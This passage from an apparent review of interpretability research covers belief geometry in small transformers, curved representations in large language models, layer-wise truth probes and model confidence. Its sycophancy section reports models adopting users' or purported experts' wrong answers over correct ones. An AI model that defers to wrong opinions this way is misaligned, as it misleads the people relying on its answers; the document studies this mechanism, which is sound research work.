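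Larger models similarly depend on several parts. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained a six-layer transformer on a puzzle in which a secret rule pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs. After the model has seen 15 pairs, for example, five outputs remain, and each should get a probability of 1/5 for the next input. The model's uncertainty matched the correct value to within 0.003 bits on average. Removing any single layer increased this error more than tenfold. One head in the first layer mattered far more than any other, while many later heads could partly replace each other.

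They also trained a nine-layer transformer on hidden Markov models, with a new one for every sequence. Its average error was below 0.0001 bits on sequences of 20 steps, the length used in training, and only 0.03 bits at 50 steps. A version trained without attention in its top two layers had an error of about 0.002 bits at 20 steps but 1.8 bits at 50. So a test at one length can make a component look almost unnecessary when the model needs it at another. These experiments measured the models' predictions, so they show which parts the calculation depends on rather than where the resulting belief can be read.

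### One large belief or several small ones

Text usually depends on many things, such as the topic, the speaker's mood and the language. A model could keep a single belief covering every combination of these, or a separate belief about each. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) call the first a joint representation and the second a factored representation, and test which one training produces.

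A joint belief about two hidden processes with two states each assigns a probability to each of the four combinations of states. Since these probabilities sum to 1, the belief can vary in three dimensions. A factored belief needs only two numbers, the probability of the first state of each process, such as 0.8 and 0.6. If the processes are independent, these two numbers determine all four joint probabilities: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for both first states, then 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08 for the rest.

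A factored belief, which keeps a separate belief about each process, loses information if the processes are linked. Suppose the observer knows that both processes are in their first state or both are in their second, with equal chances. The joint belief is (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5). If the processes are unrelated and the observer knows nothing about either, the joint belief is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The factored belief is the same in both cases, (0.5, 0.5) for each process.

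The saving grows quickly with the number of processes. The researchers used five, each with a three-dimensional belief whose entries have to satisfy one fixed condition, which leaves two free dimensions:

- The joint belief has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 entries and one condition, so it varies in 242 dimensions.
- The factored belief varies in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

Three of the five processes were Mess3. The other two were Bloch Walks, which no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can produce, although a device with one quantum bit of memory can. Beliefs about a Bloch Walk lie on a disc instead of Mess3's triangle, but both shapes are two-dimensional. Riechers and colleagues had already found this disc in the activations of ordinary networks trained on the process.

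At each step, each of the five processes produced a hidden symbol, and the five symbols together determined one of 432 tokens. The model received only the token's number, with no indication that it stood for five separate symbols or that five processes had produced them.

### What the models learned

The trained transformer had learned the factored form. A linear map from its activations recovered the correct beliefs about all five processes. Before training, about 100 dimensions were needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations. After training, 11 were enough. By this measure, a factored representation should need 10 dimensions and a joint one about 135.

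The main model represented the processes separately, and its residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint belief. Models with 480 dimensions, more than enough for either form, gave similar results. Both forms allow equally good predictions when the processes are independent, so this is good evidence that training favours the factored form even when there is room for the joint one.

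To see whether the five beliefs occupied separate parts of the residual stream, the researchers varied the symbols of one process at a time, held the other four fixed, and found which directions responded. The dimensions used by each process added up to 14, and the five processes together used 12, so they shared very few directions. For each process, most of the variation lay in a plane, and the five planes were close to perpendicular to one another.

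The trained model has learned to split each token into its five hidden parts before the first layer. The vectors it assigns to its 432 tokens vary in only about 12 dimensions, and different dimensions sort the tokens by the symbols of different processes.

A transformer's design may encourage the factored form. When the processes are independent, the probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A model that computes its scores by addition can easily produce this sum from five separate representations. Recurrent networks also ended up closer to the factored form than to the joint one, but many used more than ten dimensions.

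In each of these processes, the belief about the hidden state and the odds of the next symbol determine each other. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the model tracks only the next-symbol odds for the five processes. The Random-Random-XOR experiment is better evidence that models hold beliefs about more than the next token, but it involved only one process.

### When the processes are not independent

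Separate beliefs can be enough even if the processes influence each other. In a second experiment, the researchers arranged the five processes in a chain, so that the symbols from earlier processes affected how later processes behaved. Each token reveals all the symbols, so an observer can account for this influence and still update each belief separately. The model again used about ten dimensions.

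The researchers then added noise by replacing the real token, with some probability, with a random one. A real token is evidence about all five processes, while a random one is evidence about none. The observer can't tell which kind it has seen, so the five beliefs become linked, and a model that keeps them separate will make worse predictions.

At every level of noise, the models still reached about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When noise replaced no more than 5% of the tokens, they stayed close to the factored form. With more noise, they gradually used more dimensions and their predictions improved. Even when noise replaced half the tokens, the way the variation was divided among dimensions looked more like the factored form than the joint one.

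Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards dividing the world into parts, even when this makes their predictions somewhat less accurate. But the early stage of training may have a simpler explanation. Separate beliefs probably provide most of the improvement in prediction, and training may just make the largest improvements first. The results from the 480-dimensional models are better evidence of a bias, because the factored form gave those models no advantage in accuracy.

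### Separate beliefs in shared components

On this evidence, a particular plane of the residual stream represents a model's belief about each of the five processes, but there may be no single layer, head or neuron that holds it. The token vectors contribute to all five planes, and every later layer can read from those planes and add to them. In Piotrowski and colleagues' model, producing a single belief took at least one attention head and an MLP, and the beliefs about Random-Random-XOR could be recovered only from several layers together. Similarly, the two features in the earlier example each had a definite place in the geometry of the activations, though they shared both neurons.

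The result also partly meets Ramsey, Stich and Garon's challenge to find separate beliefs inside a distributed network. However, the five processes were separate by design, and the evidence for the planes comes only from reading activations. A direct test would be to remove one plane and check whether the model gets worse at predicting that process's symbols but no others. This would be easy to score because the researchers know the correct odds for every symbol.

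Some evidence suggests that changing such representations affects predictions. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, activations from the trained models fell into four groups that roughly matched the hidden states. Replacing an activation with one from the same group barely changed the model's predictions. A replacement from a different group changed them about 27 times as much when the tokens revealed the state fairly clearly. When the tokens revealed little, it changed them only about three times as much, and both changes were tiny. Each swap replaced the whole vector, including any information about recent tokens, so the experiment doesn't isolate the part that represents the belief.

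All of these results come from artificial data whose hidden states the researchers chose. The processes in Shai and colleagues' first study had between three and five states. Ordinary text has no agreed list of hidden states, and any realistic list would be so long that a full belief about it would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. Tests on larger models and more natural text therefore have to work without a complete set of correct beliefs, and to allow that the model may keep only a compressed version of them.

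## Do large language models show comparable shapes?

Researchers have found circles and curves in the activations of large language models, but many of these differ in kind from the triangle in the small trained models. Each point in that triangle represents a belief, in the form of a set of probabilities. Most of the shapes in large models show how a model arranges the possible values of something, such as the seven days of the week. We can't infer from a circle of days where the model would represent an even chance between Monday and Thursday.

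### Days of the week

The best-known circle comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They looked for features that need at least two dimensions and can't be split into simpler parts, unlike a location, which splits into latitude and longitude. They grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and in some groups, the days or months lay around a circle in calendar order.

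They then tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such prompts correctly. With the days numbered from 0 to 6, day *d* lies at the point (cos(2π*d*/7), sin(2π*d*/7)). They moved the activation for one day to another day's point and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation at that token, which is good evidence that the model uses the circle. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, so a model can have the shape and still be unable to calculate with it.

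In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found more support for continuity in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days at a late layer. Steering along the curve moved probability from each day to the next, while steering in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours.

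But the points between days on such a curve come from the fitting, and the model may never produce them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered the same model at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output then changed in steps, barely moving near each day and changing quickly in between. Adding a clock time to a day shifted its state by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Moving a day's state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by less than 0.02 hours, while a shift of the same size outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. The model seems to represent the days as seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

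Gupta and colleagues also tested uncertainty, with prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The states stayed close to the direction of one of the two days and moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre. So, at least in this plane, the model doesn't represent doubt between two days as a point on the arc between them, or as a blend on the straight line joining them, as in the simplex. It could still record the other candidate in dimensions outside the plane.

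### Estimating a bell curve

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.2-1B on a task where the right degree of doubt can be calculated. They gave it lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, such as "533,460,689,432", drawn from a normal distribution. This is a bell curve defined by its mean and its standard deviation, or spread. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution.

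The researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, then varied the spread from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. Each time, the activations followed a smooth curve. But adding the shift for a new mean to the shift for a new spread didn't give the activations that the model produces when both change, so the mean and spread are less neatly separated here than in the factored representations of small models.

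The curves are closer to the weekday circle than to the triangle, although Sarfati and colleagues describe them as encoding the model's posterior beliefs. After 400 numbers with a spread of 100, an ideal observer's remaining uncertainty about the mean is only 100 ÷ √400, or 5. Points along the curve therefore mostly represent different estimates, each with little uncertainty. The spread measures how much the numbers vary, which is different from uncertainty about their mean.

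Doubt about the mean matters more when the distribution changes. The model received 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, followed by numbers with a mean of 700. The mean of its predictions soon reached 700, but their spread widened sharply and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Some widening is reasonable, because someone who thought means of 300 and 700 equally likely would expect numbers with a mean of 500 and a spread of √(100² + 200²), or about 224.

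The model adapted much faster than an observer who assumes the distribution never changes. After 300 of the new numbers, that observer's estimate of the mean would be only (1,000 × 300 + 300 × 700) ÷ 1,300, or about 392. The model also adapted faster with each switch, as if it had learned that the distribution kept changing.

### Why probes work only nearby

To read the mean from the activations, Sarfati and colleagues trained nine linear probes together, one for each mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, and took the mean whose probe scored highest. This method was right 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last. Probes for neighbouring means pointed in similar directions, and the researchers could estimate the probe for 350 from those for 300 and 400. But a probe trained only to tell 300 from 350 was less accurate on pairs of means further from those two.

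A curve can produce all of these results. Suppose that the states for five means lie on a half-circle. A probe that separates 300 from 400 might use the difference between their positions, which is (0.29, 0.71):

| Mean | Position on the half-circle | Score from the 300-or-400 probe | Score from the first coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | (−1, 0) | −0.29 | −1 |
| 400 | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0.29 | −0.71 |
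| 500 | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0 |
| 600 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 700 | (1, 0) | 0.29 | 1 |

The probe gives 500 a higher score than 400, so it transfers to the next pair. But it doesn't separate 500 from 600, and it puts 600 and 700 in the wrong order, because the curve bends. Using a separate probe for each mean avoids the problem. For example, the direction (0, 1) scores 500 highest, and (0.71, 0.71) scores 600 highest.

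The half-circle also shows how steering can go wrong. To move the model's estimate from 300 to 500, the usual method is to add half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. Here that gives (0, 0). The first coordinate is right for a mean of 500, but the second is 0 when it should be 1. If the model's output also depends on the second coordinate, steering will change something besides the mean.

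In Llama, straight-line steering brought the mean of the predictions to 500 but made their spread much too wide, while steering along the fitted curve kept the spread close to 100. A model could have placed these distributions along a straight line, because averaging the log-probabilities of two bell curves with means of 300 and 700 and the same spread gives, apart from a constant, those of a bell curve with a mean of 500 and that same spread. The bend is therefore a finding about how Llama represents these distributions.

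Sarfati and colleagues describe the straight path as leaving the region where the model's normal activations lie. It may instead pass through states of doubt, since doubt between 300 and 700 should produce a wide prediction centred on roughly 500. Comparing the steered activations with those just after a switch would help decide between these explanations.

### The mood of a story

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) moved from numbers to text by giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 10 how well a concept applied to the story so far. The concepts were six emotions, six genres and six arbitrary ideas, such as animals and magic. In one story, a boy called Samuel falls into a hole, finds some trapped creatures and frees them. The happiness rating dropped when he fell, and the sadness rating rose when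 he found the creatures. After the rescue, happiness rose and sadness fell.

The researchers calculated each rating from the model's probabilities for the eleven possible answers:

rating = (0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 10 × p(10)) ÷ 10

The rating is 0.7 whether the model is certain of 7, splits its probability evenly between 6 and 8, or splits it evenly between 4 and 10. It therefore measures how sad the model takes a story to be, but not how sure it is. The framework in Bigelow and colleagues' paper treats a belief as a probability distribution, but this measurement keeps only the average.

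They then trained linear probes to predict the ratings from the activations at the end of each sentence, with only the story as input and no question about emotions. On new stories, the root-mean-square error at layer 9 was 0.09 for emotions and genres and 0.11 for arbitrary concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had evidently computed much of the information needed for the ratings before being prompted for them.

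To compare the shapes, the researchers reduced the ratings and the activations to separate low-dimensional maps. They located each concept on both maps by averaging the points where its rating was highest, then measured the distance between every pair of concepts. For the six emotions, which make only 15 pairs, the distances on the two maps had a correlation of 0.92. This measures how well the maps match, not how accurate the probes are. The correlation was 0.89 for genres and 0.71 for the arbitrary concepts, so much of the match doesn't depend on the concepts being related. The arbitrary concepts weren't fully unrelated, though, because animals in these stories often talk, which also makes the stories magical.

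Steering changed other ratings as well as the intended one. For example, pushing the model towards sadness also raised anger and lowered happiness. These side effects were larger between emotions that were close together on the map of ratings, with a correlation of 0.65. For the arbitrary concepts, the map didn't predict the side effects. Adding a probe's direction at one layer had no lasting effect, because later layers cancelled it, but adding it at seven layers worked. A difference-of-means vector worked at a single layer. Marks and Tegmark found the same gap between reading a representation and changing it when they studied truth.

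### A search for triangles in Gemma

Neither of these studies looked for a simplex, but Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for simplices in Gemma-2-9B without deciding beforehand what they should represent. Levinson took the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder at layer 20, grouped those with related directions, and fitted a simplex to the activations that each group produced on web text. Thirteen groups looked promising, of which eleven fitted a triangle and two fitted a tetrahedron.

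Activations can form a triangle without representing beliefs, because three features that are active in different contexts will also spread them between three corners. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the simplex predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature in the cluster did. Five of the 13 clusters passed, one only on points near the corners, two only on points in the interior, and two on both. For comparison, Levinson grouped features at random and ran the same test on the only three random groups that had passed the first geometric screening.

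The paper gives conflicting results for these null clusters. According to the caption of its results table, one passed the interior test, but the table's rows show that none of the three outperformed its best single feature on any of the 50 tokens tested. The abstract and text also report that no null cluster passed either test, so the caption is almost certainly wrong.

Even so, five out of 13 against none out of three is weak evidence. If all 16 clusters had been equally likely to pass, all five passes would have been real clusters about 29% of the time. The test is also easier to pass than it sounds, because it compares a position in a triangle, which is two independent numbers calculated from all the features in the cluster, with one feature at a time. If the position does better, the features are more informative together than separately, which could be true of many things besides a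 probability distribution.

Levinson also steered the model from one corner towards another and had a second model judge whether the text that followed fitted the target corner. The top score, 0.419, went to a cluster that seems to separate third-person, first-person and second-person writing. The null clusters scored between 0.150 and 0.358, and no other real cluster scored above that range. Of the five clusters that passed the predictive test, only the top one got a steering score. The judge couldn't recognise the text typical of the other four clusters' corners reliably enough to score them, so no other cluster could have done well on both tests.

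This cluster also passed only near its corners. In the interior, where uncertainty between first and third person should appear, its best single feature predicted better for most tokens. Levinson describes the results as preliminary and says that confirming them would require natural text in which the correct position in the simplex is known.

### Planting a hidden variable

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) made such text by having Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while steering it along one of eight unrelated feature directions at a time. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours. The text looks like ordinary, if rather odd, English, but the active direction is a hidden state that slightly affects the choice of words.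 Jerpelea could calculate how likely each word was in each state, and therefore what an ideal observer would believe about the state at every token.

Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on these documents alone. A linear probe on its best layer predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The probe's most probable state was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing.

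A control model learned from text made with the same eight directions, but with the state equally likely to jump to any of the other seven. It scored 0.41 on the ring documents, so most of the 0.49 doesn't depend on having learned the ring. The state can often be inferred from the words alone. The remaining 0.08 plausibly reflects knowledge of which state can follow which. This difference disappeared on the part of each document before the first change of state, where there is no earlier state to apply that knowledge to.

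Jerpelea also tested whether the eight states themselves lie on a ring. The average activations for each state formed a ring in the right order, but this could have come from traces of the previous state that remain in the activations just after a change. The previous state is always a neighbour, so these traces would pull the averages of neighbouring states together. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first change, the ring disappeared from the two directions of greatest variation.

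It could still be present in other directions. Jerpelea looked for any plane in which the averages followed a circle in the planted order, and the best fit explained 38% of the variation among them. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight items on a ring, the planted order fit best. In the control model, and in another trained on unsteered text, it ranked somewhere in the middle. So the planted order did leave a trace, but a faint one, because 38% is not far above the average over all 2,520 arrangements, which has to be two-sevenths, or about 29%.

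This still doesn't fully separate the shape of the values from the shape of the beliefs. An observer who is fairly sure that the state is 3 should give 2 and 4 more probability than 7, because the state may have just moved. Averaging those beliefs would also pull neighbours together slightly, even before the first change. Jerpelea didn't change any activations either, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the ring.

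### Curved shapes and straight readings

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that a single straight direction is often an inadequate description of a belief, whereas Bigelow and colleagues read a story's mood with ordinary linear probes. Both can be right, because a linear probe needs only one weighted sum of the activations that follows the quantity. On the half-circle, for example, the first coordinate puts all five means in order even though the states lie on a curve. Steering by adding a fixed vector, however, leaves the other coordinates unchanged when moving along the curve would have changed them. A straight direction may therefore be good enough for monitoring a model but poor for controlling it.

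The same reasoning applies to truth directions. Most truth probes compare two groups of statements, and a straight line always passes through two averages, so these experiments couldn't have revealed a bend among intermediate degrees of confidence.

Here too, reading a quantity accurately with a linear method doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) found that, in several model families, some vectors computed by last-layer attention heads vary mainly along one axis, which tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token. Erasing the axis from single layers of Pythia-410M disrupted this pattern but didn't damage the model's handling of evidence to a similar degree. They conclude that uncertainty can be read from the axis, but that the model's calculation doesn't depend on it alone.

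We also cannot infer a belief state from good predictions. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 pre-trained models sequences from hidden Markov models. With enough text, the LLMs' predictions usually came close to those of an ideal observer, but no single candidate algorithm matched the LLMs' predictions in every setting. Some of the candidates update a belief with each token, while others only learn which tokens tend to follow the last few. The researchers could also read some of the relevant information from earlier layers that later computation bypassed.

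The evidence for curved arrangements of values in large models is therefore good, and researchers have shown that changing some of these arrangements changes the output. The evidence for shapes made of beliefs is much weaker. It is strongest where researchers control the source of the text, as with the switching numbers and the planted variable. In ordinary text, it consists of a few clusters in one layer of one model.

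All of these studies also concern a single quantity or label, such as a mean, a mood or a grammatical person. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) comes a little closer to everyday belief, using probes to read the probability a model assigns to each of five possible values of a user's flight preferences. But a belief such as "the treaty failed because of the tariff" has parts that play different roles. "The tariff failed because of the treaty" combines the same concepts into a different belief, so a point on a map of concepts can't distinguish the two unless the map also records which concept plays which role. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts have no such internal structure and apply to a story as a whole, not to any character in it. Nobody has yet shown what shape a model's uncertainty about a claim like the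 one about the treaty takes.

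## Do different layers carry different kinds of belief?

Some kinds of information become readable much earlier in a language model than others. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe can separate true statements about cities from false ones by layer 4. A user's opinion about a question starts to influence the answer around layer 12, and the answer itself becomes readable at layer 17. Probing alone can't show whether the layer where information becomes readable computed it, copied it from another token or only changed its form.

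### From single facts to arithmetic

Earlier studies mostly looked for a truth direction at one chosen layer. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using nine sets of statements that take increasing work to check. The results here are for Llama-3.1-8B:

| What the model has to check | True example | Where truth becomes readable |
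| --- | --- | --- |
| One fact | Paris is in France | Early, from layer 4 |
| A negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | Early to middle |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle |
| A count over two cities | Exactly two of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle |
| A count over five cities | Exactly two of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | Late |
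| Two counts over six cities | Exactly two of these are in Germany and one in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston | Late |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) ÷ (12 − 8) = 13 | Late |

The early result for single facts fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 8B usually finishes the necessary processing of a name by about layer 5. Sums take longer, and at layer 12 the probe for equations with one operation still had an AUROC of only about 0.65.

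Counting over two cities behaves like checking two facts, probably because the model can check each city without counting. With three cities that shortcut no longer works, and the probe's AUROC fell from about 1.0 to about 0.8. Using four or five cities made little further difference, so the problem seems to be counting rather than sentence length.

A late or weak signal could also mean the model can't do the task. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer these questions. Vicidomini recommends checking this first, because activations for a task a model can't perform are mostly noise, which a researcher may mistake for a complex or distributed representation. This matters most for equations with three operations. In one version of the experiment, the probe for them reached only 0.59, which may reflect the model's arithmetic ability more than how it represents truth.

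### Matching a city to a country

Probes trained on plain statements about cities got the negated ones almost perfectly backwards at layers 4 to 10, with an AUROC near 0. In the middle layers the same kind of probe worked on both. Poulis and colleagues explain the change with Bürger and colleagues' two directions, G and P. They measured the share of the truth-related variance that each direction explained:

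| Layer | P (reverses with "not") | G (general truth) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | falling | larger than P |

These shares roughly predict the reversal. Such a probe gets negations backwards when P is longer than G, and the variance along each direction is proportional to the square of that direction's length. P is longer at layer 7, the two are about equal at layer 12, and G is longer after that.

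Bürger and colleagues also analysed layer 12. Poulis and colleagues therefore interpret the two-dimensional structure as a transitional stage rather than a general property of how models represent truth. They think probes on early layers detect the sentence's polarity, a surface feature, before the model has computed whether the sentence is true.

But the early signal must carry more than polarity. A probe that reliably gets negations backwards has to distinguish "Paris is not in France" from "Paris is not in Australia", and both contain "not". P puts "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" on the same side, and both sentences about Australia on the other, so it tracks whether the city and the country belong together. On this reading, the early layers already contain the fact about Paris, and the middle layers combine it with "not" to represent whether the sentence is true. That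 would be a difference in kind between layers. One test would be to stop later tokens from attending to "not". A probe should then still be able to read whether the city and country match, but not whether a negated sentence is true.

### Asking the model for a verdict

In another experiment, Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For single facts, negations and pairs of facts, the truth directions with this added text were almost perpendicular to those for bare statements. Ying and colleagues' results show that such angles can be misleading, but probes trained on the bare statements also did much worse at some layers when the text was added.

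The instruction also made some probes transfer better. At layer 25, it raised the average AUROC of a probe trained on one-operation equations from 0.96 to 1.0 on the three simplest kinds of statement about cities. A probe trained on two-operation equations went from weak transfer to 0.96. Transfer to real counting stayed poor. Replacing the question with an unrelated sentence or "Read the following sentence." changed the directions less and didn't improve transfer in the same way.

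Leaving out "Answer:" brought the directions back close to those for bare statements, even with the question still there. So the change seems to depend on the model being about to reply. At that point its activations may already contain something like a "yes" or "no". This would be similar for geography and arithmetic, which would explain the better transfer. The details vary between model families. In the Gemma models, probes trained on counting improved most on simple facts.

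### Where a user's opinion takes over

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy by giving seven models multiple-choice questions with a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the opinion 63.7% of the time on average.

To find where this happens, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to the vector at each layer, as if the model stopped there. When the prompt contains no opinion, Llama-3.1-8B comes to prefer the right option at around layers 16 to 19. When the prompt contains a user's wrong opinion, the model never develops a strong preference for the right option, and the user's option is clearly ahead by about layer 19. Swapping activations between the two kinds of run changed the answers in both directions. But they made the swap at the last layer, just before the output, so the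 result is little help in locating where the opinion took effect.

The logit lens also misses any information that isn't yet in the form the output uses. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, got around this with patching. They took questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly alone but wrongly after hearing an opinion. One layer at a time, they copied the last token's vector from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and calculated

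recovery = (gap after patching − gap with opinion) ÷ (gap without opinion − gap with opinion)

The gap is the score of the right option minus the score of the user's option. If the gap is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after patching, then patching restores 3 of the 6 points lost, so recovery is 0.5.

As a control, they used a prompt with no opinion and swapped two answer labels, which moved the right answer from D to B. Copying the vector from the original run had almost no effect up to layer 16 but a large effect at layer 17, so the last token evidently doesn't contain the chosen answer before layer 17. When the prompt included an opinion, recovery began to rise around layer 12. So from about layer 12 to layer 16, the vector contains information that affects the answer but doesn't yet specify it.

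Chen and colleagues think the signal carried by the early attention heads is mostly a reference, something like "the option the user prefers". A reference should lose most of its effect in a prompt where it no longer refers to anything, whereas an answer such as "Hydrogen" should still carry over. To test this, they moved the outputs of these heads into an unrelated trivia question. This raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as moving the outputs of later heads did.

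Chat training seems to strengthen the early stage in particular. The ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116 in the chat model, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The averages for the late heads were almost identical in the two models.

### Is the right answer gone?

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) argue that a wrong hint from an expert erases the right answer from the model's activations. They gave three models medical exam questions with the same wrong hint attributed to people of different rank. Llama's accuracy fell to 15% when the hint was attributed to a board-certified physician, and fell much less when it was attributed to a first-year student. Wang and colleagues had found that claimed expertise made almost no difference, but in their prompts users described their own expertise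 before the question, whereas these hints came after the question and were attributed to a third person.

The evidence for erasure comes from probes trained to read the correct option in runs without a hint. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions where the hint changed the answer, these probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% in the late layers. Guessing among four options would give 25%.

The fall shows that the probes now track the hinted option, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the right one. Without a hint, the model usually chooses the right option, so a probe trained on those runs can learn to detect the model's choice rather than the right answer. Jayabahu's ally-and-rival game had the same problem, but a new probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the truth. Joswin and colleagues didn't train new probes on the hinted runs. One of their examples is also evidence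 against erasure. When Gemma was given a wrong hint, its reasoning correctly stated what an untreated diabetic's urine test would show, but it then chose an option that contradicted that reasoning.

A model may use many of the same mechanisms for a user's opinion as for any other claim it takes from the prompt, so the layers that carry the opinion may not be specific to users or to sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes an intervention that made a model less sycophantic but also less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

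### Where a model's confidence comes from

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, studied whether a model estimates its own knowledge in the same places where it recalls facts. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe on the last layer, at the end of the question, to predict the share of correct answers, called P(IK) for "probability that I know". They then used causal tracing to compare the effects on the answer and on the probe.

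If the same parts of the model produce both the probability of the right answer and the probe's confidence, a state that restores half of the lost probability should also restore half of the lost confidence. The two recoveries matched closely, with an R² above 0.6 in most cases across eight models. Both depended on early layers at the subject's name and on later layers at the last token. The match was weaker when whole attention or MLP layers were removed, with a median R² of 0.33, but it was still better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

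The probe's confidence did not always move with the probability of the right answer. For the question "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the word "Google" made the right answer even less likely but raised the probe's confidence. Attention also often brought the answer and the confidence signal to the last token in different layers. And because the researchers trained the probe to predict right answers, damage to recall would tend to lower the probe's confidence even if the model had a separate mechanism for judging its own knowledge.

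Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied the confidence that a model states in words or numbers. They gave Gemma 3 27B a question and an answer it had produced earlier, followed by a request for a confidence rating. The model might compute its confidence as soon as it has read the answer, or only when it reaches the request.

Most of the evidence supports the earlier computation. Steering at the line break just after the answer changed the stated confidence most at layers 21 to 25, before the model had read the request. Steering at the last token of the prompt worked best at layers 30 to 35. The researchers then blocked attention between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt:

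| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the line break to the answer | about 20% | 22 to 28 |
| From the last token to the line break | about 21% | 30 to 36 |
| From the last token to the question and answer | about 10%, the same as in a control | none |

The model seems to assess the answer at the line break and retrieve the assessment later. Since blocking either connection changed only about a fifth of the ratings, there are probably other routes too. The assessment also contains more than the probabilities of the answer's words. Measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

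Interventions at the token just before the answer, where the model starts to produce it, had no effect on stated confidence. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because P(IK) estimates whether the model can answer a question at all, while stated confidence concerns a particular answer it has already given. A model could easily compute these at different tokens and depths.

### Computed, copied or reformatted

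The residual stream carries information forward, so the first layer where a probe works is more informative than later ones. But even that layer may only have copied the information or changed its form.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, give a clear case of copying. Before a certain attention head in layer 17 of a Llama-3 model, the main directions of variation in the last token's vector reveal little about which of four options the model will choose. After that head, the vectors fall into four clusters, one for each option. The head only copies whichever option it attends to, and earlier heads that respond to persuasive words in the prompt determine where it attends. The clusters therefore do not show that layer 17 makes the choice.

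Copying may also affect the layer profiles for truth. Vicidomini measured how well each component's output separated true from false statements at the layer where truth was easiest to read. Attention did better than the MLP in all 14 models tested, scoring 0.887 against 0.814 in Llama-3.2-3B, for example. The measurements were taken at the full stop, which can receive information about the fact only through attention. That layer may therefore be where attention copies the result from earlier tokens, rather than where the model computes it.

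Different interventions help to separate the possibilities:

| Possibility | How to test it |
| --- | --- |
| Attention copied the information from another token | Block attention between the two tokens, a few layers at a time |
| The information was already there in another form | Swap the vector at an earlier layer, where the probe reads nothing, and see whether the later reading changes |
| A particular component produced the information | Replace only that component's output and repeat the reading in later layers |
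| The vector holds a reference and not the content itself | Move it into an unrelated prompt |
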